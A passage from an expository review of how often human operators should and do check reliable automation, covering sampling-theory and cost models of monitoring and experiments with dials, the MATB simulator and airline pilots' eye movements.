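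Above that minimum, it was harder to predict how often operators would look. They looked more often when a variable was drifting towards a limit, when they had just adjusted a control, or when anything unusual seemed to be happening. Crossman and his colleagues thought that even a moderately accurate estimate would require a much more detailed analysis, covering how quickly the operator's uncertainty grows and what each look demands of the operator. Moray concluded that simple models that treat looking as a random process were inadequate, and that a better model would have to account for forgetting, variables that move together, and the operator's own actions. He thought one earlier model was promising, but it had apparently never been developed beyond its original definition.

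Moray was discussing situation awareness in that address, but his test for complacency also requires a model that can predict how operators should keep track of a plant. He and Inagaki had objected four years earlier that nobody was comparing operators with an optimum, and he was still calling for a model detailed enough to provide one.

The failure rate of very reliable automation is also hard to estimate. Suppose a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure. It may never fail, or it may fail about three times every 1,000 hours, since a system with that rate would still run for 1,000 hours without a failure about one time in twenty. Nobody can calculate a precise sampling rate from a failure rate this uncertain, and operators can't be expected to know the failure rate better than the engineers do.

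Later modellers have attempted richer tasks than watching gauges. In *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation*, Jokinen and colleagues (2021) modelled a driver who divides attention between the road and tasks inside the car. Their driver behaves as well as possible within human limits, such as seeing little or nothing of one task while attending to another. This is a fairer benchmark than an ideal monitor with unlimited memory and instant eye movements, but someone must still set the model's penalties for poor performance in advance. A modeller who adjusts those penalties until the model behaves like real drivers may have explained their behaviour, but can no longer use the model to judge whether that behaviour is optimal.

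So Parasuraman and Manzey were probably right about most real workplaces, at least in 2010. But their doubt does not justify inferring complacency from missed failures. Without an optimum, an investigator can only make a weaker claim, such as that the controller did not follow the procedure.

### What would count against each side?

Moray argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency, and evidence that some operators look too seldom would not refute that. It would refute a stronger view sometimes attributed to his side of the debate, that operators who miss rare failures are generally sampling well. To show that operators look too seldom, researchers would need a record of looks that falls clearly below an optimum they fixed beforehand. A decline in looking over time would not be enough, because an operator who starts with no idea how reliable the automation is should look often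 at first and less as evidence accumulates. The decline would have to continue below the optimum.

A diagnosis of complacency would be undermined if operators looked at or above the optimal rate and still missed many failures, or if they were looking at the right gauge when they missed them. Researchers can avoid this only by defining complacency as missing failures, but then no evidence about where or how often operators looked could count against the diagnosis. Moray's defenders can protect their position in a similar way. Almost any sampling rate is optimal for some weighting of the effort of looking against the harm of missing a failure, so someone who chooses the weighting afterwards can excuse almost any operator.

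Experimenters could avoid the dispute over how to weigh the tasks, at least in a simulator, by prompting some participants to check the gauges more often. If the prompted group caught more failures and did no worse at tracking and fuel management, the unprompted group had been checking too little, however the tasks are weighted. If tracking got worse, the answer would again depend on the weights. The 1993 experiment came close to this design, but the experimenters changed the automation instead of prompting participants to check more often.

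## How often should an operator look at something that rarely fails?

Engineers first worked out how often a person should look at an instrument by treating each look as a sample of a signal. A moving pointer traces a curve over time, and each glance gives one point on that curve. The sampling theorem, from communications engineering, gives the lowest sampling rate that lets someone reconstruct the whole curve. If the pointer never varies faster than *W* cycles per second (its bandwidth), 2*W* evenly spaced looks per second are enough.

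Suppose the fastest swing of the volunteer's fuel gauge, from high to low and back, takes 20 seconds. The bandwidth is 0.05 cycles per second, so she needs to look every 10 seconds, or twice per cycle. If she looked only every 20 seconds, she might see the pointer in the same place each time and conclude that it was not moving.

Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, used the theorem to estimate how much of a person's time an instrument takes up. They assumed that a look lasts longer when the person has to read the pointer more precisely. If *A* is the typical size of the pointer's swings and *E* is the error the person may make in reading it, the instrument takes up this share of the person's time:

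2*W* × (*m* + *k* log₂(*A*/*E*))

Here *m* is the time needed to move the eyes and take the briefest possible look, and *k* is the extra time for each doubling of precision. If a look at the fuel gauge lasts 0.7 seconds in all and the volunteer looks at it every ten seconds, the gauge takes up 7% of the volunteer's time. A designer can add up these shares for a whole panel to see whether one person could keep up with it.

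### Why the theorem does not suit a sudden failure

The theorem is meant for someone who wants to know the reading at every moment. Most people who watch instruments are "check-reading", as Senders and colleagues called it. They want to know only whether the value is inside its limits, so they can ignore most of the curve.

The theorem also applies only to signals that have a highest frequency. A gauge that can jump abruptly, as in a sudden failure, has no highest frequency because a jump contains components of every frequency. The theorem therefore gives no finite sampling rate for such a gauge.

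The MATB shows the mismatch. Its pointers wander constantly, and how fast they wander determines how often an operator would have to look to follow them. But they wander in much the same way whether the automation will miss two malfunctions in the next ten minutes or seven, so an operator who applied the theorem would look equally often in both cases. If the automation instead held a reading perfectly still, the bandwidth would be zero and the theorem would require no looks at all, however much damage a failure might do.

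How often an operator should look for a rare failure depends on how likely the failure is, how long it lasts, how much effort each look takes, and how much harm missing the failure would do.

### Carbonell's queue of instruments

*Human Visual Sampling Processes* (Senders, Carbonell and Ward, 1969) describes how a monitor who only wants to catch out-of-range readings can use each reading to decide when to look next. Just after a look, she knows where the pointer is. As time passes she becomes less sure, and the probability that the pointer has crossed its limit rises. She looks again when this probability reaches a threshold, which depends on how burdensome a look is and how serious an out-of-range value is. She can wait if the pointer was near the middle of its scale, but she needs to look again almost at once if it was close to its limit.

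Carbonell (1966), in *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling*, extended the idea to a pilot with a whole panel to watch. While the pilot reads one instrument the others wait, like customers in a queue with one clerk. The pilot always serves the instrument that it would be most risky to leave. If *P* is the probability that an instrument has passed its danger mark since the last look, and *C* is the cost of letting that happen, its priority is:

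*C* × *P*/(1 − *P*)

Suppose an instrument's priority is its severity multiplied by *P*/(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance that it is out of range. An altimeter with a severity of 10 and a 5% chance of being out of range has a priority of 0.53. The fuel gauge changes slowly, so its chance is only 0.1%, but running out of fuel has a severity of 500, which gives the gauge a priority of 0.50. A minor indicator with a severity of 1 has gone unread for so long that its chance has reached 90%, and its priority is 9. The pilot reads the minor indicator first, then the altimeter, then the fuel gauge. Senders and colleagues explain that dividing by 1 − *P* is meant to make the pilot eventually read every instrument, including the less serious ones.

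In this model, the only drawback of looking at one instrument is that risk builds up on the others in the meantime. The 1969 simulation assumed that each look took 0.4 seconds. A reliable automatic system would stay a low priority for a long time after each look. If it became half as likely to fail, the pilot would wait roughly twice as long before checking it again, as long as the other instruments' demands stayed the same.

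The model's costs could come from an estimate of the real risks in each phase of flight. Senders and colleagues also suggested choosing the costs that best reproduced a pilot's behaviour. These fitted costs would describe the pilot's priorities but could not show whether those priorities were right.

### Sheridan's costly samples

In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970), Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, assigned an explicit cost to looking. He considered a supervisor who resets the controls after each look, using the best information available. His procedure calculates in advance the average value of a look over everything it might reveal, then finds the waiting time that gives the highest payoff.

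Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, describes a trade-off in how long a supervisor waits between looks. Waiting longer reduces the effort spent looking per second, but the last reading goes stale until it is no better than a guess based on the long-run average. The supervisor should look again when the value of the last reading, minus the effort of looking per second, is at its highest.

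Suppose a fresh reading is worth 10 points a second, its value halves every ten seconds, and each look deducts 20 points. If the supervisor waits two seconds between looks, the reading is still worth 8.7 points a second, but the deduction averages 10 points a second, for a net of −1.3. With a wait of seven seconds the net is 3.3, which is about the best possible. With a wait of twenty seconds it falls to 1.5, because the reading is worth only 2.5 points a second by then.

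When automation rarely fails, a reading stays informative for a long time. Suppose the volunteer looks and finds all the gauges normal. If the automation misses two malfunctions every ten minutes, there is an 82% chance that it will miss none in the next minute. If it misses one every 2,000 hours, the chance is above 99.999%. Sheridan's reasoning therefore supports long gaps between looks at reliable automation, unless missing a failure would have extremely serious consequences.

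Moray proposed extending the rule to several instruments by counting, as a drawback of each look, the chance that something important happens elsewhere during it. The longer the look, the greater that chance. Moray and Richards had recorded the eye movements of radar operators, who rarely looked at a board of written information but tended to stay on it when they did. Their figures imply that an average look at the board lasted about three seconds, compared with less than two for the fighter aircraft on the screen. A hard-to-read display takes longer to check, so even an ideal monitor would check it less often.

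Sheridan and Rouse compared people's behaviour in a prediction task with the optimal strategy and found that people tended to avoid long prediction intervals even when those were best. In Moray's later terms, this is probably closer to scepticism than to complacency.

### A worked example with brief failures

None of these models was built for a failure that appears without warning and disappears ten seconds later, as in the MATB. The following model illustrates that case with invented costs.

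Failures arrive at random, on average *f* per second, and each stays visible for *D* seconds. A look costs *c* and a missed failure costs *L*. The monitor looks at random moments, on average *r* times per second, and recognises every failure she looks at. The probability that none of her looks falls within the *D* seconds of a given failure is exp(−*rD*), where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Looking and missing together cost her, per second:

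*cr* + *fL* exp(−*rD*)

If she looks more often, the first term rises and the second falls. The total is lowest where one more look would save exactly what it costs, which is where *c* = *fLD* exp(−*rD*). So the best miss probability is:

exp(−*rD*) = *c*/(*fLD*)

and the best looking rate is *r* = ln(*fLD*/*c*)/*D*, where ln is the natural logarithm.

*fLD* is approximately the expected saving from a single look by a monitor who otherwise never looks. A failure is on display for a fraction *fD* of the time, so she has about that chance of finding one, and finding it saves *L*. If *fLD* is less than *c*, even that first look is not worth taking, so she should never look.

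Suppose one miss in the MATB is as bad as 100 looks. At high reliability, with two failures every ten minutes, *fLD* is 3.33*c*, so the optimal monitor looks every 8.3 seconds on average and misses 30% of the failures. At low reliability, with seven failures in the same time, *fLD* is 11.7*c*, so the optimal monitor looks every 4.1 seconds on average and misses 8.6%.

Both monitors miss an average of 0.6 failures every ten minutes, because the failure rate cancels out when we multiply it by the miss probability, leaving *c*/(*LD*). As automation improves, an optimal monitor of this kind will miss a larger share of failures but the same number in a given time, as long as looking is still worthwhile. We should therefore expect the detection rate of someone who is monitoring well to fall as automation becomes more reliable.

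With these costs, the two halves of the constant-reliability group in the 1993 experiment should have detected 70% and 91% of the failures. That difference could easily have gone unnoticed in groups this small.

The predictions depend heavily on the price of a miss, which nobody told the participants.

| Cost of a miss | Two failures in ten minutes | Seven failures in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 looks | Never looks, misses all | Looks every 11.8 s, misses 43% |
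| 50 looks | Looks every 19.6 s, misses 60% | Looks every 5.7 s, misses 17% |
| 100 looks | Looks every 8.3 s, misses 30% | Looks every 4.1 s, misses 8.6% |
| 1,000 looks | Looks every 2.9 s, misses 3% | Looks every 2.1 s, misses 0.9% |

The model is less realistic in the bottom row, because someone who looks at the gauges every two or three seconds has little time left for the joystick, and each further look would surely harm joystick control more than the one before.

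The constant group missed two-thirds of the failures on average. For a monitor with the better automation, that miss rate would be optimal if one miss were as bad as about 45 looks. With the worse automation, it would be optimal only if one miss were as bad as about 13 looks. So if both halves of the group really did miss about two-thirds, they could not both have been optimal under the same trade-off between misses and looks, at least if they looked at random and recognised any failure they looked at.

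Looking somewhat less often than the optimum also makes little difference overall. Suppose there are two failures every ten minutes and a miss is as bad as the effort of 100 looks. The best monitor looks every 8.3 seconds and misses 30% of the failures, so her looks and misses together are equivalent to 132 looks every ten minutes. If she looked every 12 seconds, she would be complacent in Moray's strict sense and would miss 43% of the failures, but her total would rise only to 137, which is less than 4% worse. An experimenter who finds that someone looks less often than the optimum should therefore also report how much worse the person's total is.

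If the automation fails only once in half an hour, as in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, *fLD* is 0.56*c* and the optimal monitor ignores the gauges. Looking would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 180 times as bad as a look. If the automation fails once in a working year of 2,000 hours, a miss would have to be more than 720,000 times as bad. That ratio is absurd for a desktop simulation, but it could easily be right for a fault that might destroy an aircraft.

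### Regular looks and lasting failures

The random looks in this model are wasteful. The monitor sometimes looks twice within a second and sometimes not for half a minute. Suppose she looks exactly every *T* seconds instead. If *T* is no longer than *D*, she catches everything and pays only for her looks, so the cheapest choice is *T* = *D*. If *T* is longer than *D*, she misses a share 1 − *D*/*T* of the failures, and her cost per second is:

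*c*/*T* + *fL*(1 − *D*/*T*) = *fL* − (*fLD* − *c*)/*T*

When *fLD* is greater than *c*, this cost rises as *T* gets longer, so the operator should look every *D* seconds. When *fLD* is less than *c*, it falls as *T* gets longer, so she should never look.

If a miss in the MATB is as bad as 100 looks, the operator should look every ten seconds at either level of reliability. She would make 60 looks every ten minutes and miss nothing, though she would need to look slightly more often to leave time to press the key. Over the same ten minutes, the random monitor's looks and misses add up to the equivalent of 132 looks at high reliability and 207 at low reliability.

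For brief failures like these, Moray's defence of operators therefore holds only if something prevents them from looking at regular intervals, and many things in a busy task would. Senders and colleagues argued that with almost any mixture of instruments of different bandwidths, an operator can't look at each one at regular intervals because several keep coming due at the same time. An operator who wanted to look every ten seconds would also have to keep track of the time while flying the aircraft.

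Real operators probably fall between perfectly regular and completely random looking. If the volunteer looks every 8.3 seconds on average, she will miss none of the failures with regular looks, 30% with completely random looks, and about 16% if her gaps vary evenly between almost nothing and 16.6 seconds. Two people can therefore look equally often and miss very different numbers of failures, so experimenters have reason to record the spacing of looks as well as their number.

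The advice never to look also depends on the failure going away by itself. In Carbonell's model, a deviation lasts until the pilot corrects it, as many real failures do. Suppose failures occur at a rate of *f* per second, each look carries a loss of *c*, and each failure adds a loss of *h* for every second it goes unnoticed. A monitor who looks every *T* seconds finds a failure after *T*/2 seconds on average, so her average loss per second is *c*/*T* + *fhT*/2. The interval that minimizes this loss is √(2*c*/(*fh*)).

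If every ten seconds of delay in noticing a failure is as bad as making 100 looks, an operator should look every 7.7 seconds when there are two failures in ten minutes, and every 4.1 seconds when there are seven. She should look every 19 seconds for a failure that comes once in half an hour, and every 20 minutes for one that comes once in 2,000 hours. Making the automation a hundred times more reliable would lengthen the gap between her looks only tenfold. She could justify not checking at all if failures were brief and fairly harmless, but not if they lasted and kept doing damage.

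### Why reliability drops out of Bagheri and Jamieson's model

Bagheri and Jamieson calculated an optimum for all three MATB tasks together in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assumed that a person can look at only one task at a time and that each look lasts a second. Experienced operators can manage half a second, but the participants had never used the simulation. The combined sampling rate for the gauges, tracking and fuel therefore cannot exceed one look per second.

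They then gave each task an error score between 0 and 1. For the gauges, it was the share of automation failures that the person missed. For tracking, it was the share of time that the aircraft spent outside its target area, and for fuel, the share of time that the tanks were outside their limits. The score was 1 if the person never looked at the task and 0 if the person looked at nothing else. Between these points, they assumed that the score fell along a smooth curve, nearly flat at both ends, so an extra look would help little if the person was looking very rarely or very often.

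To find the shape of the curves, the researchers asked people to look at one task at a time to the beat of a metronome. Five people did the tracking task for five minutes at each pace, and three did the fuel task for four ten-minute blocks at each pace. For the gauges, the researchers averaged the detection rate over the moments when a person could have started looking. The fuel results fluctuated widely because success depends so much on the person's strategy for working the pumps.

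Total cost was lowest with a look at the tracking task every 1.5 seconds, the gauges every 4.3 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. The gauges received 23.2% of looks when the automation was highly reliable and 22.8% when it was not, practically no difference.

Bagheri and Jamieson explain that because failures come at random and without warning, a person has to look equally often to catch, say, 90% of them, whether there are two or seven. This keeps the optimal rate of looking the same only if catching 90% of two failures is worth as much as catching 90% of seven. In their model it is, because they scored the share of failures missed and not the number. Missing one failure out of two counts as 1/2, while missing one out of seven counts as 1/7, so the penalty for each miss rises in exact proportion as failures become rarer. If we score misses this way in the model with random looks, *fL*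 stays constant and the optimum does not depend on reliability there either.

Their scoring suits an experiment in which participants are told that the three tasks are equally important, but it is less suitable for a real system. The damage from an undetected engine fault presumably does not depend on how many other faults the automation has handled, so each miss should carry a fixed penalty. An ideal monitor who looks at irregular intervals would then check reliable automation less often.

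Looking less often than every 4.3 seconds might do little harm. A fault stays on the screen for ten seconds, so someone who looked every nine seconds without fail could catch nearly all of them. In the model, the only drawback of looking is that it takes time from the other tasks, and there was time to spare, since a person at the optimum could do almost perfectly on all three tasks. Bagheri and Jamieson allowed for this by comparing the penalty for each participant's looking with the lowest possible penalty. They found that people with highly reliable automation began well short of the optimum but moved towards it. They intended the optimum as a reference point, not a target, since real participants also have to look away from the screen to find keys.

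They also doubted that the simulated task needed automating, because someone who looked at the gauges at the optimal rate could catch almost every malfunction without any automation. We may learn less about the workplace from an experiment on whether people neglect automation if the automation gives them so little help.

### What the ideal monitor has to know

Each calculation assumes the monitor already knows things a real operator would have to learn, and each gives a different answer when failures become rarer.

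| Calculation | What the monitor must know | Effect of rarer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling theorem | The bandwidth of the signal | None |
| Queue of instruments | The last reading of every instrument, how fast it may drift, its danger mark and the cost of passing it | Longer waits, but always another look |
| Costly samples | How fast a reading goes stale and what a look costs | Longer waits |
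| Brief failures, random looks | The failure rate, how long a failure lasts, and the costs of looking and missing | Fewer looks, then none |
| Brief failures, regular looks | How long a failure lasts, and whether looking is worthwhile at all | None, until looking stops being worthwhile |
| Lasting failures, regular looks | The failure rate, the cost of a look and the cost of delay | Longer waits, but always another look |
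| Bagheri and Jamieson's three tasks | How performance on each task improves with more looks | Almost none |

An operator who never hears about the failures she misses will underestimate the failure rate, and the model with random looks shows how far this error can grow. Suppose she starts at the true optimum but estimates the failure rate only from the failures she notices. After each long stretch of work, she adjusts how often she looks to suit her new estimate.

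Suppose an operator estimates the failure rate from only the failures she catches, and one miss counts as much as 100 looks. With seven failures every ten minutes, this does little harm. She settles at a look every 4.2 seconds and misses 9.5% of the failures, instead of the 8.6% she would miss if she knew the true rate. With two failures every ten minutes, she never settles. She starts by looking every 8.3 seconds and misses 30% of the failures, so she underestimates the failure rate and looks every 11.8 seconds. She then misses more, and her interval grows to 15.5, 21.8 and 49 seconds. After that, she concludes that the gauges are not worth checking.

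The operator could avoid the mistake if she knew that failures last ten seconds, because she could then work out what share of them she was probably missing and correct her estimate. An experimenter could also prevent it by telling her each time she missed one.

Twenty years before he and Inagaki questioned the evidence for complacency, Moray warned that operators might treat very unlikely events as impossible and gradually stop looking at the instruments that would reveal them. Learning theory predicts the same thing, since a habit that is never rewarded tends to die out, and operators get no reward for checking an instrument that never shows anything wrong. Bagheri and Jamieson likewise suggested that less reliable automation might keep people monitoring better, because it would reward them for looking more often.

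Moray did not expect operators to solve this problem by themselves, and called for research on how to train them for very rare events. He also suggested that where operators have to call up each display on a screen, a computer could record what they had checked and remind them of anything they had left too long. To decide how long is too long, its designers would need to estimate how often each system fails and how serious a missed failure would be.

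## Do people match their looking to how often things change or fail?

People look more often at a gauge that changes more often. The psychologist John Senders showed this in an experiment he ran in 1954 and published ten years later. For an hour a day over thirty days, five students watched four dials whose pointers wandered unpredictably, and pressed a switch whenever a pointer crossed a limit. A camera filmed samples of their eye movements. The pointers' bandwidths (*W*) ranged from 0.08 to 0.64 cycles per second. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter report in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (2018) that looks per second rose almost linearly with bandwidth, following 0.05 + 2.44*W*. The students therefore looked at every dial somewhat more often than the 2*W* looks per second that the sampling theorem requires.

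Operators who supervise good automation are watching for rare events, so the slow dials are the most relevant, but none of those four was very slow. In 1966 Senders and colleagues described a harder version with six dials, two of which hardly moved. Five high-school students practised for about ten hours before the filming. The table gives averages for the three students whose recordings went as planned.

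| Bandwidth (cycles per second) | Looks per minute the theorem requires | Looks per minute, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| 0.05 | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| 0.12 | 14.4 | 19.0 |
| 0.20 | 24.0 | 25.5 |
| 0.32 | 38.4 | 35.8 |
| 0.48 | 57.6 | 49.4 |

The students looked at the slowest dial nearly four times as often as the theorem requires, and at the fastest dial a little less often than required. If a slow dial is a fair stand-in for reliable automation, this is the opposite of complacency, which would mean looking at the slow dial too rarely.

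Two successive looks at the same dial appear on film as one long look, so Senders and colleagues used the theory itself to estimate how many repeat looks went uncounted. This correction raises the count for the fastest dial by two-thirds and barely changes the count for the slowest, which makes the students seem closer to the theorem than they were. In the uncorrected data, they looked at the fastest dial only 2.3 times as often as the slowest, although its bandwidth was 16 times as high.

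The extra looks at the slow dials may not have been a mistake. By the theorem, a student could have gone about 15 seconds without checking the slowest dial. Senders and colleagues suggested that students would have forgotten the last reading by then, so they needed to look more often than a machine that stores every reading.

The students also had little chance to find out whether dividing their looks differently would have worked better. The experimenters promised bonuses for accuracy but paid random amounts, and never told the students how they had done. Beginners in the four-dial experiment had also looked too often at the slow dials and too seldom at the fast ones, but they stopped doing so within about five hours. With six dials, the tendency lasted through ten hours of practice, perhaps because the slowest dials were so much slower.

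People also miss statistical patterns that would let them look less often. When Senders and colleagues made two of the six dials move almost together, with a correlation of 0.9, only one student in five noticed. As a group, the students spent about 7% less time on the pair than two independent dials would have needed.

### The dial that stopped moving

An equipment fault produced the result most relevant to the complacency debate. During one student's recording, the pointer on the fastest dial never moved. The student looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second, 5 times in the fourth and not at all in the tenth. The student redistributed those looks about equally among the other five dials, whether slow or fast.

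This student had learned over ten hours of practice that the dial changed more often than any other on the panel, but stopped looking at it after it had been still for ten minutes. Moray later feared that operators would do the same, but by the sampling theorem the student was right to stop. The evidence is one recording of one person, and nobody restarted the dial to see how long the student would take to notice.

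### The replication with an eye tracker

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 university students. Their eye tracker took 2,000 readings a second, while Senders's camera had taken 12 frames a second. After practising for only twenty seconds on a single dial, each student watched seven 90-second videos of the dials with the 1966 bandwidths and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed its threshold.

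The new results almost matched Senders's. Looks per second were about 0.2 + 0.61*W* in the first video and 0.2 + 0.68*W* in the last, compared with 0.18 + 0.61*W* in the uncorrected data from Senders's six-dial experiments. By any of these formulas, a person looks at the slowest dial about once every four or five seconds.

These slopes are far below the 2.44 of the four-dial experiment, but the figures are probably not comparable. A slope of 2.44 would mean more than three looks a second across the four dials, and Senders thought people could manage at most about 2.5 looks a second. The 2.44 therefore probably includes the correction for hidden repeats. With that correction, the 1966 slope was 1.34.

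The students in the replication still caught only 31% of the threshold crossings on the slowest dial, against 47% or more on each of the others. So people can look at a source several times as often as the theorem requires and miss about two-thirds of its events. This is possible because a key press counted only if it came within half a second of the crossing. Someone who looks every four or five seconds will often be looking at another dial during that one-second window. It is also hard to tell exactly when a slow pointer crosses a line.

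The slope depended heavily on where the dials were on the screen. With the two fastest dials in the middle, the slope was 1.00, and students looked at the slowest dial about 8 times a minute. In the layout that demanded the most eye movement, with the slowest dial at the top middle, the slope fell to 0.44 and they looked at that dial about 15 times a minute. Their detection rate for it there was only 16%, the lowest for any dial in the experiment. The extra looks seem to have come from the dial's convenient position, and they didn't improve detection.

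The intervals between the students' looks also varied with the pointer's position and speed. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and they tended to look at a fast-moving pointer whichever way it was going. They may therefore have been reacting to movement at the edge of their vision without having learned the bandwidths.

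To test this, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, showed the videos to 33 students, who in half of the trials could see only the dial they were looking at. With this restricted view, the slope fell from 0.47 to 0.095, so the students looked at fast and slow dials almost equally often, and their detection rate fell from 47% to 31%. They did learn a little during each one-minute trial, giving the faster dials more of their time at the end than at the start. Hours of practice with a fixed layout might have taught them much more.

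This limits what we can conclude about automation from the dial experiments. Operators can see a busy dial moving, but the MATB gauges give no such clue to the automation's reliability, so an operator can learn the failure rate only by finding failures. If people depend on visible movement to divide their attention, they should adjust much less well to reliability than to bandwidth.

### The SEEV model

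The best-known attempt to put these influences together is the SEEV model of Christopher Wickens and colleagues. The letters stand for salience (how far something stands out), effort (how far the eyes or head must move), expectancy (how often the person expects something to happen there) and value (how much it matters). In one version, which Jarvis (2017) quotes in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, the probability of looking at an area is:

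*s* × salience − *ef* × effort + *ev* × expectancy × value

The small letters are weights. To apply the model, researchers commonly rate each area on each factor, often just by ranking the areas. They calculate the share of looking each area should receive, then correlate these predictions with the shares an eye tracker recorded. Suppose a researcher gives tracking an expectancy of 3, fuel 2 and the gauges 1, treats the three as equally valuable and ignores salience and effort. The predicted shares are 50%, 33% and 17%.

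A close fit would not show that the person looked optimally, because a correlation is high whenever the shares of looks rise and fall together, even if the person badly neglects one source. Suppose the best division of looks were 60% to tracking, 30% to fuel and 10% to the gauges, and an operator gave them 70%, 28% and 2%. The correlation between the two sets of numbers is above 0.99, yet the operator looks at the gauges only a fifth as often as is optimal.

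Expectancy and value help determine where a person should look, and so does effort, insofar as moving the eyes takes time. Salience describes what catches the eye, whether or not it is worth looking at. A researcher who includes salience because it improves the fit is therefore describing both good and bad looking habits.

The factors that affect where people look are also hard to separate. In 1950 Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded where 40 pilots looked during landings and took the number of looks as a measure of an instrument's importance. Moray suggested that the pilots may have looked at some instruments more because their pointers moved faster. Nobody can check this because Fitts and colleagues did not record the readings. Eisma and colleagues found a similar problem in the SEEV model, since fast dials are also more salient and people may assume that they matter more.

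Neither Senders nor Eisma made any dial more important than the others, so their experiments cannot show whether people look often enough at something that rarely fails but does great damage when it fails. In three small experiments for a 2005 dissertation, Michael Fleetwood varied the points for catching an event and found that the points affected how people looked.

### When only the failure rate differs

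Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, tested whether people supervising several automated displays would give less attention to the more reliable ones. Each of their 96 participants supervised displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, at both high and low workload. The participants spread their attention roughly equally across the displays throughout the experiment, and detected about the same share of failures on each. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, presumably because a false alarm draws attention to itself.

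A 70% reliable display fails six times as often as a 95% reliable one. Relative to the number of failures, people looked too much at the best display or too little at the worst. Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people at first trust the system as a whole, without a separate level of trust for each display. That fits the results, but looking equally at all the displays can be optimal when failures are brief and looks are regular.

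Participants adjusted more in an experiment with alarms. In *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) gave 65 engineering students the three MATB tasks for half an hour. Four groups had an alarm that lit up when a gauge went out of range, and a fifth group had none. The alarm's reliability differed between groups but stayed the same for each person. The experimenters told the students the alarm was imperfect, but not how imperfect. *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, an earlier account of the experiment by the same researchers, also reports how many of the alarm's misses the students caught.

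| Alarm reliability | Faults the alarm missed in ten minutes | Reliability as students rated it | Share of those faults students caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 5 | 67% | 75% |
| 75% | 4 | 72% | 71% |
| 87.5% | 2 | 80% | 58% |
| 93.75% | 1 | 87% | 51% |

Students with the two most reliable alarms spent little time looking at the gauges, and this hardly changed over the half hour. Those with the 75% alarm spent somewhat more time, which also stayed steady. Among students with an alarm, only those with the least reliable one looked more from block to block, and their increase was similar to that of students with no alarm. The increase came when the alarm was silent, which is when a student who distrusts it has reason to check.

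The evidence that people adjust their looking to small differences in reliability is weaker than this suggests. Much of the statistical effect comes from the group with the least reliable automation, which missed just one more fault every ten minutes than the next group's. Onnasch and colleagues also counted fixations, the brief pauses of the eye on one spot. A count of fixations is closer to a sampling rate than total viewing time is, but the share of fixations on the gauges did not differ significantly between groups. The detection rates in the table did not differ significantly either, though each group had only 13 students.

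If we take those rates at face value, the adjustment was too small. With random looks and perfect recognition, a student must look about every 7 seconds to catch 75% of ten-second faults, and about every 14 seconds to catch 51%. Students with the worst alarm would then have looked twice as often as students with the best, for faults that were five times as common. Under the cost model with random looks, if missing a quarter of the faults was optimal with the worst alarm, students with the best alarm should not have looked for faults the alarm missed. So either students with the best alarm looked too often, or those with the worst alarm looked too rarely.

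The ratings support the first explanation. Students rated the two poorer alarms about correctly but underrated the two better ones. They thought the best alarm missed about 13% of faults, twice the true figure. Unnoticed failures should have raised the ratings instead. But people tend to avoid the ends of a rating scale, and they don't always act on the ratings they give.

People can also look too much when automation is unreliable. Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Wickens and others in which people controlled a simulated drone with an alarm that caught only 60% of events. They looked at the alarmed task more than people who had no alarm, but still performed worse on it. In the MATB experiment, students with the least reliable alarm got worse at tracking over the half hour, while every other group improved.

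### Why one group adjusted and the other did not

The students with alarms each had to learn one failure rate, while the participants in the 2019 experiment had to learn three at once and remember which display had produced each failure. A busy person may well notice that the automation sometimes fails but not keep a separate tally for each display.

The studies also differed in what people gave up by looking at a display. Students who looked at the gauges less could watch the tracking task more and immediately see the marker staying closer to its target. Looking at one automated display instead of another brings no such visible benefit. The mix of errors may also have mattered, because the students' alarms never gave false warnings, while the displays in the 2019 experiment did.

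An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the three displays but giving each participant either three good ones or three poor ones, all equally reliable. If people with poor displays looked at them more than people with good displays did, the difficulty would be in telling the displays apart. Otherwise, it would be in the display task itself.

Instructions can also shift attention. In 2025, Stasch and Mack, in *When automation fails*, had 48 people perform four MATB tasks while the tracking was manual, fully automated, or automated with failures half of the time. Participants caught slightly more gauge faults when reliable automation did the tracking (an average of 5.2, compared with 4.8 when they tracked manually), so they used at least some of their spare attention. Telling them to prioritize tracking had a larger effect, lowering the average from 5.4 to 4.7. But the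 experimenters scored participants on how often they switched between tasks, so these results show what people can do when rewarded for a pattern of looking, and are weak evidence of the pattern they would choose themselves.

### Where pilots look when the autopilot is on

Airline pilots change where they look far more than any of these students. Jarvis recorded the eye movements of 17 crews in a Boeing 737 simulator as they flew routine arrivals into Heathrow, and compared the same 375 seconds of each flight. With the autopilot off, the pilot flying spent 213 seconds looking at the attitude display, which shows whether the aircraft is level. With the autopilot on, this fell to 48 seconds, while time on the navigation display rose from 18 seconds to 53.

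The autopilot still turns and descends the aircraft, so the attitude display probably varied about as much as in manual flight. If pilots had matched their looking only to bandwidth, they would not have looked at the display three-quarters less. They presumably looked less because they no longer needed it to steer. The UK regulator advises pilots to watch the instruments just as they would when flying manually, which Jarvis thinks may be unrealistic.

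Jarvis's more worrying finding is that the second pilot, whose job is to monitor, also looked less at the attitude display when the autopilot was on (40 seconds, down from 59) and more at the navigation display. Both pilots therefore shifted their attention in the same direction, when one might have covered what the other was neglecting.

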